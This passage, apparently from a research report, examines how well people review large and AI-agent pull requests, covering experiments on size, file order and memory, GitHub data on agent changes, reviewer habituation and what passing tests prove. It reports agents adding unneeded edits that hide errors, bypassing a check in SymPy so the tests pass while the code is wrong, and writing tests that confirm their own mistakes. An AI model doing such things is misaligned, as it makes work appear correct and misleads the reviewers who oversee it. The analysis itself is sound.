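|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
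| Cyclomatic complexity | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Defects found (average) | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.5 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 57 | 6 | 15 |
| Review time (average minutes) | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |

Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a piece of code, so it rises with every condition or loop. When the true number of defects is known, defect density is again a poor guide to the share that reviewers find. Density was more than twice as high in change B as in change A, but reviewers found the same share in both. From the small change to change A, density fell to about a ninth, while the detection rate fell by less than half.

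The small change might just have had easier defects, so Baum and colleagues compared how often reviewers found one kind of mistake, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. The small change contained one, which 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found. Change A contained two; 19 reviewers (38%) found one and 16 (32%) found the other.

Of the 25 people who read change A straight after the small change, ten found the swap in the small change but missed the first swap in change A, and nobody did the opposite. If the two swaps had been equally easy to find, the chance of all ten people missing only the one in change A would be 1 in 1,024.

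This is strong evidence that one particular swap was easier to find than two others. It is weaker evidence about swaps in general, because the study had 50 reviewers but only three defects. Reviewers also always read the small change first, so tiredness could have contributed to the difference, but it probably wasn't the main cause. They found the swaps in change A about as often when they read it last (10 and 8 of 25) as when they read it second (9 and 8 of 25).

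The experiment differed from ordinary review in ways that could have raised or lowered the detection rate. The reviewers didn't know the project and couldn't ask the author anything. They were told to look only for errors in how the code works and to report anything they suspected, which probably raised the detection rate. The researchers didn't analyse false alarms. The code also had far more defects than usual, and one participant remarked that they rarely saw code that bad.

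### Time per line

People spent much less time on each line of the larger changes. Based on the averages in the table, they reviewed about 220 lines an hour for the small change, 520 for change B and 1,230 for change A. The speed for change A is above the 1,000 lines an hour that Smart Bear considered too fast for real reading, yet reviewers found as large a share of the defects in change A as in change B. This may be because moved code is quick to check, or the equal shares may be a coincidence, since the two changes contained different defects.

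The 50 participants tended to find more defects the longer they spent reviewing, about one more for every 15 minutes of total reviewing time (0.068 per minute). The study also measured factors such as experience, tiredness and memory, but reviewing time was the only factor kept in the statistical model of total defects found. It accounted for about 28% of the variation between people.

The order of the reviews gives a similar figure. On average, people spent 30 minutes on the first large change they reviewed and found 3.7 defects, compared with 21 minutes and 3.0 defects on the second. That is 0.7 fewer defects in about nine fewer minutes, or one defect for every 13 minutes. At that rate, people would have needed roughly another half hour per large change, on top of the 25 minutes they spent, to match the detection rate of the small change. This extrapolation is crude because people find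 the easiest defects first, and later ones would presumably take longer.

None of this shows that more time causes better reviews. Baum and colleagues let participants decide how long to take, and careful people may both read for longer and notice more. People who find many defects also need time to write them up. Testing whether extra time helps would mean assigning reviewers different amounts of time for the same change.

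### Defects that need two pieces of code

The swapped values are an example of what researchers call a delocalized defect, one that a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. In the small jEdit change, the two relevant lines are in different files. Slightly simplified, they are:

```java
// in the file that stores the columns
void columnMoved(int from, int to)

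// in the file that reacts to the user's mouse
model.columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
```

Each line looks fine on its own. A reviewer has to compare them to see that the first takes the old position and then the new one, while the second passes them in the opposite order. Both positions are whole numbers, so the computer accepts them in either order. The same change also contained local defects, such as an off-by-one error in a check on the column number, which a reviewer could spot without looking at anything else.

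To find the swap, a reviewer has to remember the order while reading on, or suspect a problem and go back to check. Working memory, the short-term store people use for such tasks, holds only a few separate items, although people can combine several into one, as an experienced programmer might by thinking of "old position, new position" as a single pattern. The two lines were close together in the small change, with little to read in between, but in a change with 15 or 21 separate parts, a reviewer may have read a lot of unrelated code before reaching the second half of the defect.

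If limited memory makes delocalized defects harder to find, reviewers with better memory should find more of them. Baum and colleagues scored 45 of the reviewers on how many letters, out of 50, they could remember while doing sums. The scores had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.24 with the number of delocalized defects found and −0.01 with the number of local ones. A tau of 0.24 means that when two reviewers differed in both memory score and delocalized defects found, the one with the better memory had found more in at least 62% of cases. If there were no relationship, the figure would be 50%.

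The effect is modest, though it appears where the theory predicts. After adjusting for reviewing time, reviewing habits and whether people took part online or at their company, a score ten points higher on the memory test was associated with finding about 0.9 more of the six delocalized defects in the three changes. Some people with high scores still found few, so a good memory seemed necessary for finding many of these defects but not sufficient.

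The evidence that memory overload explains the effect of size is weaker. If it does, people with lower memory scores should lose the most when going from a small change to a large one. The researchers tested this and found nothing close to a significant difference. They concluded that the lower detection rate could come from overload or from people deciding to put in less effort. With 45 people, most of whom scored near the top of the memory test, the study could only have detected a large difference.

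They also tried to reduce the strain on memory by reordering the parts of each change on the page. The typical reviewer who saw related parts next to each other found 10.1 defects an hour, compared with 7.0 for those who saw them scattered, but results varied so much that the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The averages were closer, at 9.9 and 9.1. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants for this test, but they got 50 and had to split them into three groups.

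The worse orders don't seem to have made people drop out. Of the 37 people who dropped out during a large review, 23 (62%) were looking at one of the worse orders. But 64 of the 100 large reviews that people finished also used a worse order, because of how the researchers paired the orders.

Both halves of a swapped call were in the diff, but the monthly report in the invoice example was not, and a better memory doesn't help reviewers check code they haven't seen.

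### The first file and the last

Attention could also fade during a review, whatever the code contains. Reviewers often go through files in the order shown. According to Bacchelli (2022), they started with the file shown first in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list. But Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Bouraffa and colleagues in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from the alphabetical order.

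In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position in a change affects whether people find a defect in it. They wrote a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and put one defect in each of two files. According to the documentation in one file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. In the other, a missing `break` statement meant that the shipping cost for the United Kingdom was multiplied by both its own rate and the rate for all other countries. Fifty-six participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and fifty saw them the other way round.

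| | First | Last | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount defect | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Shipping defect | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.35 |

Fregnan and colleagues summarise the first row as 64% lower odds of finding the defect when its file came last. The odds fell from 34/22 (1.55) when the file came first to 18/32 (0.56) when it came last. The probability of finding the defect fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms.

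Later papers have misreported this figure. Rahman and colleagues write that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected than bugs in the last. That reverses the comparison and treats odds as probability. It also extends the result to bugs in general, although it comes from the discount defect alone. The original paper makes this last mistake once too, in its discussion. Calculated correctly, reviewers were 69% more likely to find the discount defect when its file came first. For the two defects together, they found 57% of those in the first file and 40% of those in the last, so a defect in the first file was 43% more likely to be found.

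Fregnan and colleagues conclude that position affected whether reviewers found the discount defect, but they detected no effect for the shipping defect, a missing `break`. They suggest that the discount defect demands more thought, because the reviewer has to compare the code with the documentation, while people can learn to recognise a missing `break` on sight. One participant who found the missing `break` said they always look for it because they had forgotten it in their own code. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Reviewers also found the shipping defect somewhat more often when it came first, and the difference between the two effects is well within what chance would produce.

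Of the 50 participants who found exactly one of the two defects, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. The evidence for some effect of position is therefore stronger than it appears from the two separate p-values, but it still comes from two defects in one change, and from 106 of the 372 people who opened the experiment. Most of the others hadn't completed it.

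Memory is an unlikely explanation here. The researchers kept the files largely independent, with no connection between the two faulty ones, so reviewers had little to remember from the first file by the time they reached the last. Fading attention fits better, since participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. But people who are losing interest also scroll faster, so the experiment can't separate the effects of tired reading from those of quick reading. Total reviewing time had no detectable relationship with finding either defect, unlike in the jEdit experiment.

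After the researchers showed them the defects, most reviewers didn't believe that position had affected them (73% for the discount defect and 76% for the shipping defect). Asking reviewers whether they read the end of a long change as carefully as the beginning is therefore not a good way to find out.

### Complicated logic

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a code change that came with a proposed revision, a small edit offered in response to a reviewer's comment. GitHub and similar platforms let people accept such edits with one click. The experiment varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was labelled as written by a person or by an AI, and whether the revision was correct.

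The researchers counted accepting a correct revision or rejecting an incorrect one as appropriate. They called accepting an incorrect revision over-compliance (a missed defect) and rejecting a correct one under-compliance (a false alarm). Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The labels had no detectable effect on the decisions, and the effect of complexity didn't detectably depend on the labels.

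The abstract doesn't give the acceptance rates. A significant result with 385 people could be a gap of ten percentage points or thirty, and the difference matters a great deal in deciding how much to worry about complicated changes. The abstract also doesn't specify whether the complex code was longer than the simple code, as complex code usually is.

If complex code only made it harder to tell right from wrong, people should accept more wrong suggestions and also reject more correct ones. But the increase the researchers report is in wrong acceptances, which fits their expectation that people under strain would rely on the suggestion in front of them. Reviewers may be giving suggestions the benefit of the doubt when they can't follow the code. A complicated change may therefore get through review more easily than a simple one that is equally wrong, at least where accepting takes one click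 and rejecting means explaining why.

The jEdit experiment is a weak test of this. Change B was half as long as change A but had a cyclomatic complexity of 83, compared with 57 for A, and reviewers found 35% of the defects in each. Perhaps A's extra length made it as hard to check as B's extra complexity did. Baum and colleagues suggest that they may have happened to choose two equally difficult changes, or that detection stops falling once a change is hard enough. Two changes aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

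### Length alone

None of these studies varied length while keeping everything else the same, and none used a change close to a thousand lines long. The longest, change A, had 490 lines, but it also had more files, conditions and defects than the small change it was compared with. Fregnan and colleagues used the same change of roughly 250 lines throughout. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), reviewers saw the same code either as one mixed pull request or as two separate ones. Those who saw two raised fewer false alarms but did not find more defects.

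Newer experiments tend to use even less code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of how reviewers treat code labelled as AI-written, gave participants four Python files averaging 77 lines. The researchers deliberately avoided dependencies between files, which is sensible for studying the label's effect but meant that reviewers did not have to connect distant pieces of code.

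A cleaner test would plant the same defect in the same function and surround it with 50, 300 or 1,000 lines of correct code, so that only the amount of reading changed. A second version could keep the length fixed and move the two halves of a delocalized defect further apart. Baum and colleagues propose a similar test, using artificial changes that separate size from complexity but are less realistic.

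An experiment with a thousand-line change would struggle to keep its participants. Of the 92 people who submitted the small jEdit review, 50 finished all three reviews, even with a chance of winning €200. Those who left had on average done worse on the small change. Fregnan and colleagues chose five files partly because they expected more people to abandon a longer review. Those who finished reviewing a thousand lines would probably be unusually patient, and they would find a larger share of the defects than colleagues who approve such a change after skimming it.

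## Are agents' pull requests larger, and how closely do people read them?

GitHub records from 2025 don't clearly show that agents submit larger changes than people do. Much larger changes would matter because the evidence on size suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of the defects in them. Agents do write more lines than developers when both do the same task, but many of the additional lines are tests, and people may be giving agents smaller tasks. It is harder to establish how closely people read agents' changes, because the records include comments and approvals but don't measure attention.

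Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan compiled from GitHub in 2025. It covers five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The November 2025 version contains 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories and, for comparison, 6,618 labelled as human.

### Lines, files and commits

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones. They describe the human ones as larger on every measure and express the gaps as Cliff's delta. This is the share of all human-agent pairs in which the human pull request is larger, minus the share in which the agent's is larger. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to be larger, and a delta of 1 means that every human pull request is larger than every agent one. If one ignores ties,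 the delta converts directly into the probability that a randomly chosen human pull request is larger than a randomly chosen agent one.

| | Cliff's delta | Chance that a random human pull request exceeds a random agent one |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.54 | 77% |
| Files touched | 0.45 | 72% |
| Lines deleted | 0.45 | 72% |
| Lines added | 0.28 | 64% |
| Lines changed in total | 0.32 | 66% |

Ogenrwot and Businge rate the differences between agents' and people's pull requests as small for lines added and total lines changed, medium for files touched and lines deleted, and large for number of commits. They conclude that agents differ from people mainly in how they spread a change over files and commits.

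The result for commits doesn't fit the reported totals. The agent pull requests contain 440,295 commits, or about 18 each, while the human ones contain 23,242, or fewer than 5 each. The result and the totals could both be correct if a few agent pull requests have hundreds of commits and the typical one has very few, but without the full distribution it's hard to be sure which group usually has more.

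The dataset's human pull requests have problems too. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked by hand any of the 6,618 "human" pull requests that had a suspicious username or description. They removed 1,044, nearly one in six of the total, because bots or AI agents had created them. Ogenrwot and Businge don't report a similar check. Such mislabelling would normally make the two groups look more alike than they are. Duma and colleagues also explain that AIDev's compilers chose the human sample to match the characteristics of the agent pull requests, so it may not represent what people usually submit.

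Counting only merged pull requests also leaves out many of the large ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites Destefanis and colleagues, who found that, for every agent they studied, larger changes were less likely to be merged. If maintainers reject large agent changes more readily than large human ones, the merged agent changes will look smaller than the ones reviewers receive.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), a smaller study, found less difference between agent and human pull requests. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests of each kind from popular Python projects, using AIDev and newer GitHub data up to November 2025. Most differences were too small to matter in practice. Agents touched slightly fewer files, as in the larger study, but used slightly more commits. Their pull requests were about as likely as human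 ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, though bugs in such recent changes have had little time to surface.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that published studies reach opposite conclusions about whether agents' changes are larger than people's. These studies cover different agents, projects and months, and each compares people and agents doing different work.

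### Edits that the task did not need

A fairer comparison gives agents and people the same task. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) does this with 18 AI models on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects, each with the fix a developer wrote, and DeepSWE has 113 longer tasks in five languages. The comparison includes only attempts that passed the task's tests, which left 6,728 changes from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE.

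On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, or 1.09 times as many when test files are excluded. The second ratio is the safer comparison because the benchmark stores developers' tests separately from their fixes. Agents' diffs are therefore longer to read mostly because agents also write tests.

Goel and colleagues then asked how much of each change the task needed. They split each change into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. To these blocks they added all edits to test files, which this method can't grade, and called the total "extra edits".

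| Kind of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | not given separately |
| Comments and formatting | 5% | not given separately |

On average, 11% of the code units in an agent's SWE-bench change were unneeded. This average counts every change equally, and most changes are small. Of the 14,591 code units checked against the developers' fixes, 3,753 (26%) were unneeded according to the tests. The unneeded code is therefore concentrated in the larger changes, where reviewers already have more to read.

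Developers leave unneeded code too. By the same test, their changes averaged 14% unneeded code units, compared with 11% for the agents' changes. Of the 18 models, 11 left significantly less than developers, and only the three Gemini Flash models left significantly more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers both left about 20%.

In the shop example, suppose the agent had also changed a neighbouring function so that refunds no longer reduced a customer's total spending. The tests would pass with or without that edit, so the method would count it as unneeded, and a reviewer would be right to question it. If the agent had instead repaired the monthly report, the method would count that edit as unneeded too, because no test covers the report, even though the shop needed that repair most.

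To reduce this problem, Goel and colleagues had an AI model write small scripts that compared the program's behaviour with and without each suspicious unit, and with the developer's own fix. They also counted a unit as needed if it made the program behave as the developer's fix did. By this test, only 3% of the developers' code units were unneeded, and the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers instead of 2.3 points better. The test can hardly count against developers, because it compares their changes with themselves. Whether agents appear to leave more unneeded code than people therefore depends on the test used.

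There is firmer evidence that 89% of the agents' unneeded code units changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error on an unusual input, so reviewers can't safely skim them. No person has yet judged these units, so we don't know whether maintainers would want them removed.

The amount of unneeded code also varies a lot between models that solve about the same number of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code units per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Asking a model to justify each part of its change and drop what it couldn't justify removed about a third of the unneeded code, but about a third of the code it dropped was needed.

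(All three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they ran every model through GitHub's Copilot tool. The results might differ with other software around the same models, and none of them cover changes that failed the tests.)

The benchmark and the GitHub records can both be accurate. If agents write twice as many lines per task but people mostly give them small, well-defined tasks, the agents' pull requests could be about as long as human ones, or shorter.

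### How many agent pull requests get a review

Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and a person visibly took part in only 16%.

The 61% seems to be due more to which projects use agents than to maintainers neglecting an agent's code. In projects that had both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agent ones had no review, against 35% of the human ones. A person took part in 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

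Duma and colleagues also counted pull requests with no comments as unreviewed, so their figures for unreviewed changes include ones that someone approved without commenting.

On agent pull requests, 26% of the comments people wrote were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Not counting these instructions or other messages to automated systems, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one in the same projects. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks", and the comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the change.

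The share of agent pull requests that get no review may also have changed quickly. Agarwal and colleagues collected the full history of projects in another public dataset of agent activity. Among merged agent pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% by early 2026, about the rate for human pull requests. Maintainers may have become more careful, or different projects may have started using agents.

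Agarwal and colleagues say their results depend on whether a developer who asks an agent for a change and then checks it counts as its reviewer or as something closer to its author. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the one who had requested it, compared with 21.5% of human pull requests where nobody but the person behind the change looked at it. Agent pull requests get independent review more often than human ones if the requester counts as a reviewer, and less often if the requester counts as an author. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot changes treats the requester more like an author.

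Approvals have a similar problem. *Merged, Not Measured* compares changes in five projects, where maintainers merged 41% of agent pull requests and 80% of human ones. Once somebody other than the author had approved a change, the two were about equally likely to be merged (95% and 96%). The gap arises before approval, partly because human authors can often merge their own work without anyone else's approval. In one of the projects, Airbyte, other people approved 17 of 162 human pull requests and 72 of 169 agent ones, but 152 of the human ones were merged. An agent's change there was about four times as likely as a person's to get an independent approval, but much less likely to be merged.

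### More rounds of discussion

When people do comment on agent code, the exchange tends to be a little longer than for human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, but only 6,519 of them involved a person reviewing an agent's code. Conversations that a human reviewer started about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, and those about agent-written code were 11.8% longer, or just under 2 rounds.

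The additional rounds don't necessarily mean closer reading. Agents reply to comments, so two thirds of these conversations continued after the reviewer's opening remarks. In one, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its change into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then explained that it couldn't create pull requests, and the conversation ran to 16 turns. Requests for explanation made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments on agent code, compared with 31% on human-written code, and bare instructions were much more common. This may be because reviewers see less value in asking an agent for its reasons, or because agents' tasks are simpler.

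Zhong and colleagues report that a related code change followed 47.6% of conversations about human-written code but only 17.5% of those about agent code. They counted a change only if the conversation ended without the AI joining in, which was true of nearly all conversations about human code but only about a third of those about agent code. Within that third, roughly half led to a change, which is no worse than for human code. They also counted a change only if the pull request was merged, which lowers the figure for agents regardless of what the reviewer achieved.

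### The same 400 reviewers over seven months

A person who has approved 50 sound changes from an agent may start reading the next one less carefully. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Habituation at the Gate* by comparing each reviewer's early reviews with their late ones. They used the 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, which gave 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

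A review on GitHub can approve the change, request changes, or only comment. The last of these is the remainder in the table.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose unevenly throughout the period. It averaged 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews and 36.8% in the late half. A paired test on the 400 reviewers found that this difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). Over the same period, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

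The 22% fall in comments on specific lines was also statistically significant. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more tended to have a larger fall in comments (a correlation of −0.56). The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that is mostly waiting time, so it doesn't show that people read for longer.

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations:

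- **Trust calibration.** Reviewers learn from experience that the agents' code is usually good, and reasonably approve more of it.
- **Workload.** Reviewers have a growing backlog, take longer to get to each change, and in the end approve it.
- **Habituation.** After many uneventful reviews, people inspect less and approve by reflex.

They favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who were only calibrating their trust would approve more pull requests but inspect them just as deeply.

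This argument is weaker than it looks, because much of the correlation may come from the way GitHub records reviews. A "comment only" review nearly always contains a comment, while an approval needs none, so the number of comments falls almost automatically when a reviewer moves from commenting to approving for any reason, including better code. A reviewer who reads every line but finds fewer problems also writes fewer comments.

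The study's main limitation, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that it did not measure how good the agents' code was each month. All four agents with enough reviews to analyse received updates during 2025. If the code improved, competent reviewers' approval rate should rise. The data can't show whether the rate rose because the 400 reviewers became careless or because they noticed an improvement.

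Yu and colleagues made several attempts to rule out better code, and each of them leaves room for doubt:

- They fitted a model for each reviewer with both experience and calendar date in it, and experience predicted approval better. But for any one person the two rise together, so ten or twenty reviews can't separate them well.
- The median size of the pull requests stayed flat, which rules out smaller changes but not better ones.
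- Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (about 9 or 10 points each). This fits a change in the reviewers. It also fits three products that all improved in the same year.
- Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent ones rose. This makes a general drift towards leniency unlikely. But if people increasingly gave the easy tasks to agents and kept the hard ones, both trends would follow without any change in how carefully anyone reads.

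Agarwal and colleagues' finding that more agent pull requests get a human review over time is compatible with habituation, although they present it as a contradiction. The data on the 400 reviewers exclude changes that nobody reviews, so reviews could become more common and more superficial at the same time. The periods also barely overlap, since the 400 reviewers' data end in mid-2025, about when the fall in unreviewed changes begins.

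To settle the question, researchers would need to count defects. They could plant similar defects in changes that the same people review early and late, or have independent experts grade a sample of the approved changes from each period. If reviewers caught a smaller share of defects in the later period while the code stayed equally good, habituation or workload would be the likely cause.

### Under a mandate to double output

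Workload is easier to study inside a company, where researchers can see everything that reviewers receive. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company put no limit on engineers' use of AI tools. It shared its records with the researchers but had no part in the analysis.

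It got close to the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed over the same months, which is fairly strong evidence that AI caused much of the increase. But developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

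The pull requests also grew, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The new median is well below the 200 lines at which size is usually considered a concern, but each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before.

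Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviews were increasingly approvals without a comment. The 400 reviewers on GitHub showed a similar pattern, but in this case there is direct evidence of a heavier load, although the code may also have improved.

The rates at which developers undid merged changes or fixed them later did not rise. These rates are the study's closest measure of missed defects, so the result is mildly reassuring. But with twice as many pull requests, a flat rate means about twice as many changes undone. The rates also leave out defects that nobody had noticed by April 2026, and automated reviewers may have caught some defects that people no longer caught.

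### What reviewers say about it

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large software company, then surveyed others there between 29 July and 21 August 2026. They report 2,590 respondents, but fewer than half were asked about review burden, and between 638 and 905 people answered each of those questions. Between 242 and 317 people compared the present with the time before AI-assisted coding.

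| | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

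In addition, 56% said review drained them more than it used to (24% disagreed), and 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume (22% found it easier). However, descriptions improved, and people were about evenly divided on whether changes now came with less evidence of testing.

People who used AI to help them review were, if anything, slightly more likely to struggle with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because a heavy load had led them to try it.

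The survey measured opinions, not how many defects got through review. Only 9% of the people invited took part, so those with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented. The questions also cover AI-assisted work in general, much of which a developer writes together with a tool, so the answers aren't specific to agent pull requests. Still, the survey includes reviewers' own reports of reading less thoroughly than they wanted, which a record of approvals can't show.

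Interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents gave similar results. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that developers had difficulty reviewing agent-written code and settled for efficient rather than perfect checking. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

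## How much does a passing test prove about an agent's change?

Passing tests make it more likely that an agent's change is correct, but they don't prove it, because real tests don't catch every faulty change. How much more likely depends on the share of faulty changes that the tests catch. Benchmark studies suggest that this share can be around 60% when developers wrote the tests for the same task. It can be far lower when an agent tests its own code.

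### Working out what a pass is worth

Suppose 70 of every 100 changes that an agent writes are correct, and correct changes always pass the tests. If 60% of the 30 faulty changes fail, the other 12 pass along with the 70 correct ones. A change that passes then has a 70 in 82 chance, or about 85%, of being correct.

| Share of faulty changes the tests fail | Faulty changes that pass | All changes that pass | Chance that a passing change is correct |
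|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| 20% | 24 | 94 | 74% |
| 60% | 12 | 82 | 85% |
| 100% | 0 | 70 | 100% |

If *c* is the share of changes that are correct and *d* is the share of faulty changes that the tests fail, then

P(correct | pass) = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*))

A pass multiplies the odds that a change is correct by 1/(1 − *d*), which is 2.5 for the stronger tests in the example and 1.25 for the weaker ones.

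The value of *c* has to describe the changes before anybody ran the tests. Agents often run a project's tests themselves. Suppose the agent in the example does so and withholds any change that fails. Every change that reaches the reviewer will then pass CI, and 85% of them will be correct, but the CI pass adds no evidence because the agent has already withheld the changes that fail. A reviewer who knows from experience that 85% of the agent's changes are correct, and then counts the pass as further evidence, would arrive at 94%, which is too high.

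### Faulty changes that pass benchmark tests

Researchers can't easily measure what share of faulty changes fail the tests in a live project, but they can estimate it with SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes with tests that developers wrote or updated for their own fix, and the agent doesn't see them.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing changes from three AI tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers edited as part of their fix. When the researchers ran every test file in each project, 68 of the changes (7.8%) broke something. One changed how Django encodes session data so that it no longer matched the function that decodes it, and SWE-bench hadn't run the test for the decoder.

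Running every test still missed some faults. Wang and colleagues had an AI model write new tests that would pass on the agent's version and fail on the developer's, or the reverse. The new tests exposed different behaviour in 260 of the 877 changes (29.6%). Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so they read 77 of the 260. They judged 22 definitely incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing changes were wrong. The estimate is too low if any of the undecided changes were wrong.

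One of the incorrect changes was to SymPy, a mathematics library that wrongly gave an error about imaginary coordinates when users created a point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent made the library skip the check in that mode. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library then also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to strengthen existing tests. The model wrote tests for lines the existing tests didn't reach, invented plausible but wrong fixes that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 changes from the 30 highest-ranked agents that had passed the original tests (about 20%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

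Those two scores give an estimate of *d*. If the strengthened tests are right, 37.8% of the leading agent's attempts were faulty. The original tests rejected 21.2% of its attempts, or 56% of the faulty ones. The same calculation for the other four agents in the top five gives 60% to 65%, so the stronger tests in the example are about as good at catching faulty changes as this benchmark's original tests.

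These estimates are too high if the strengthened tests also miss faults, and too low if those tests reject correct changes. Yu, Cao and colleagues found new tests that would reject correct changes in 53 of the 500 tasks, because the tests required details specific to the developer's own fix. They corrected these tests by hand. If they had dropped those tasks instead, the new tests would have rejected about 15% of the passing changes.

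The researchers also read 100 of the rejected changes and found that 47 had faulty logic and another 35 fixed only part of the problem. In one Django task, for example, the agent had to give a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but their test used a password that was already text, so 25 changes without the conversion passed the test. With those changes, a password stored as a number would cause an error.

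A reviewer of an agent's pull request usually has weaker evidence than a benchmark's tests provide. Those tests exist because a developer had already solved the task. In a live project, CI runs the tests that existed before the task and any the agent added.

### Tests by the agent that wrote the code

In the shop example, the agent decided that customers without orders should have an average of zero and then wrote a test that checks for zero. The test passes whether or not zero is the right answer. Someone who had read only the task might have written a test that expects no average, and that test would have failed. An agent that misunderstands a task is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in its tests, especially when it can see its own code while writing them.

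Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five AI models and short Python tasks. The models wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers kept those that ran but gave wrong answers, and for each task used the one whose fault was hardest to expose. The models then wrote tests under different conditions. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

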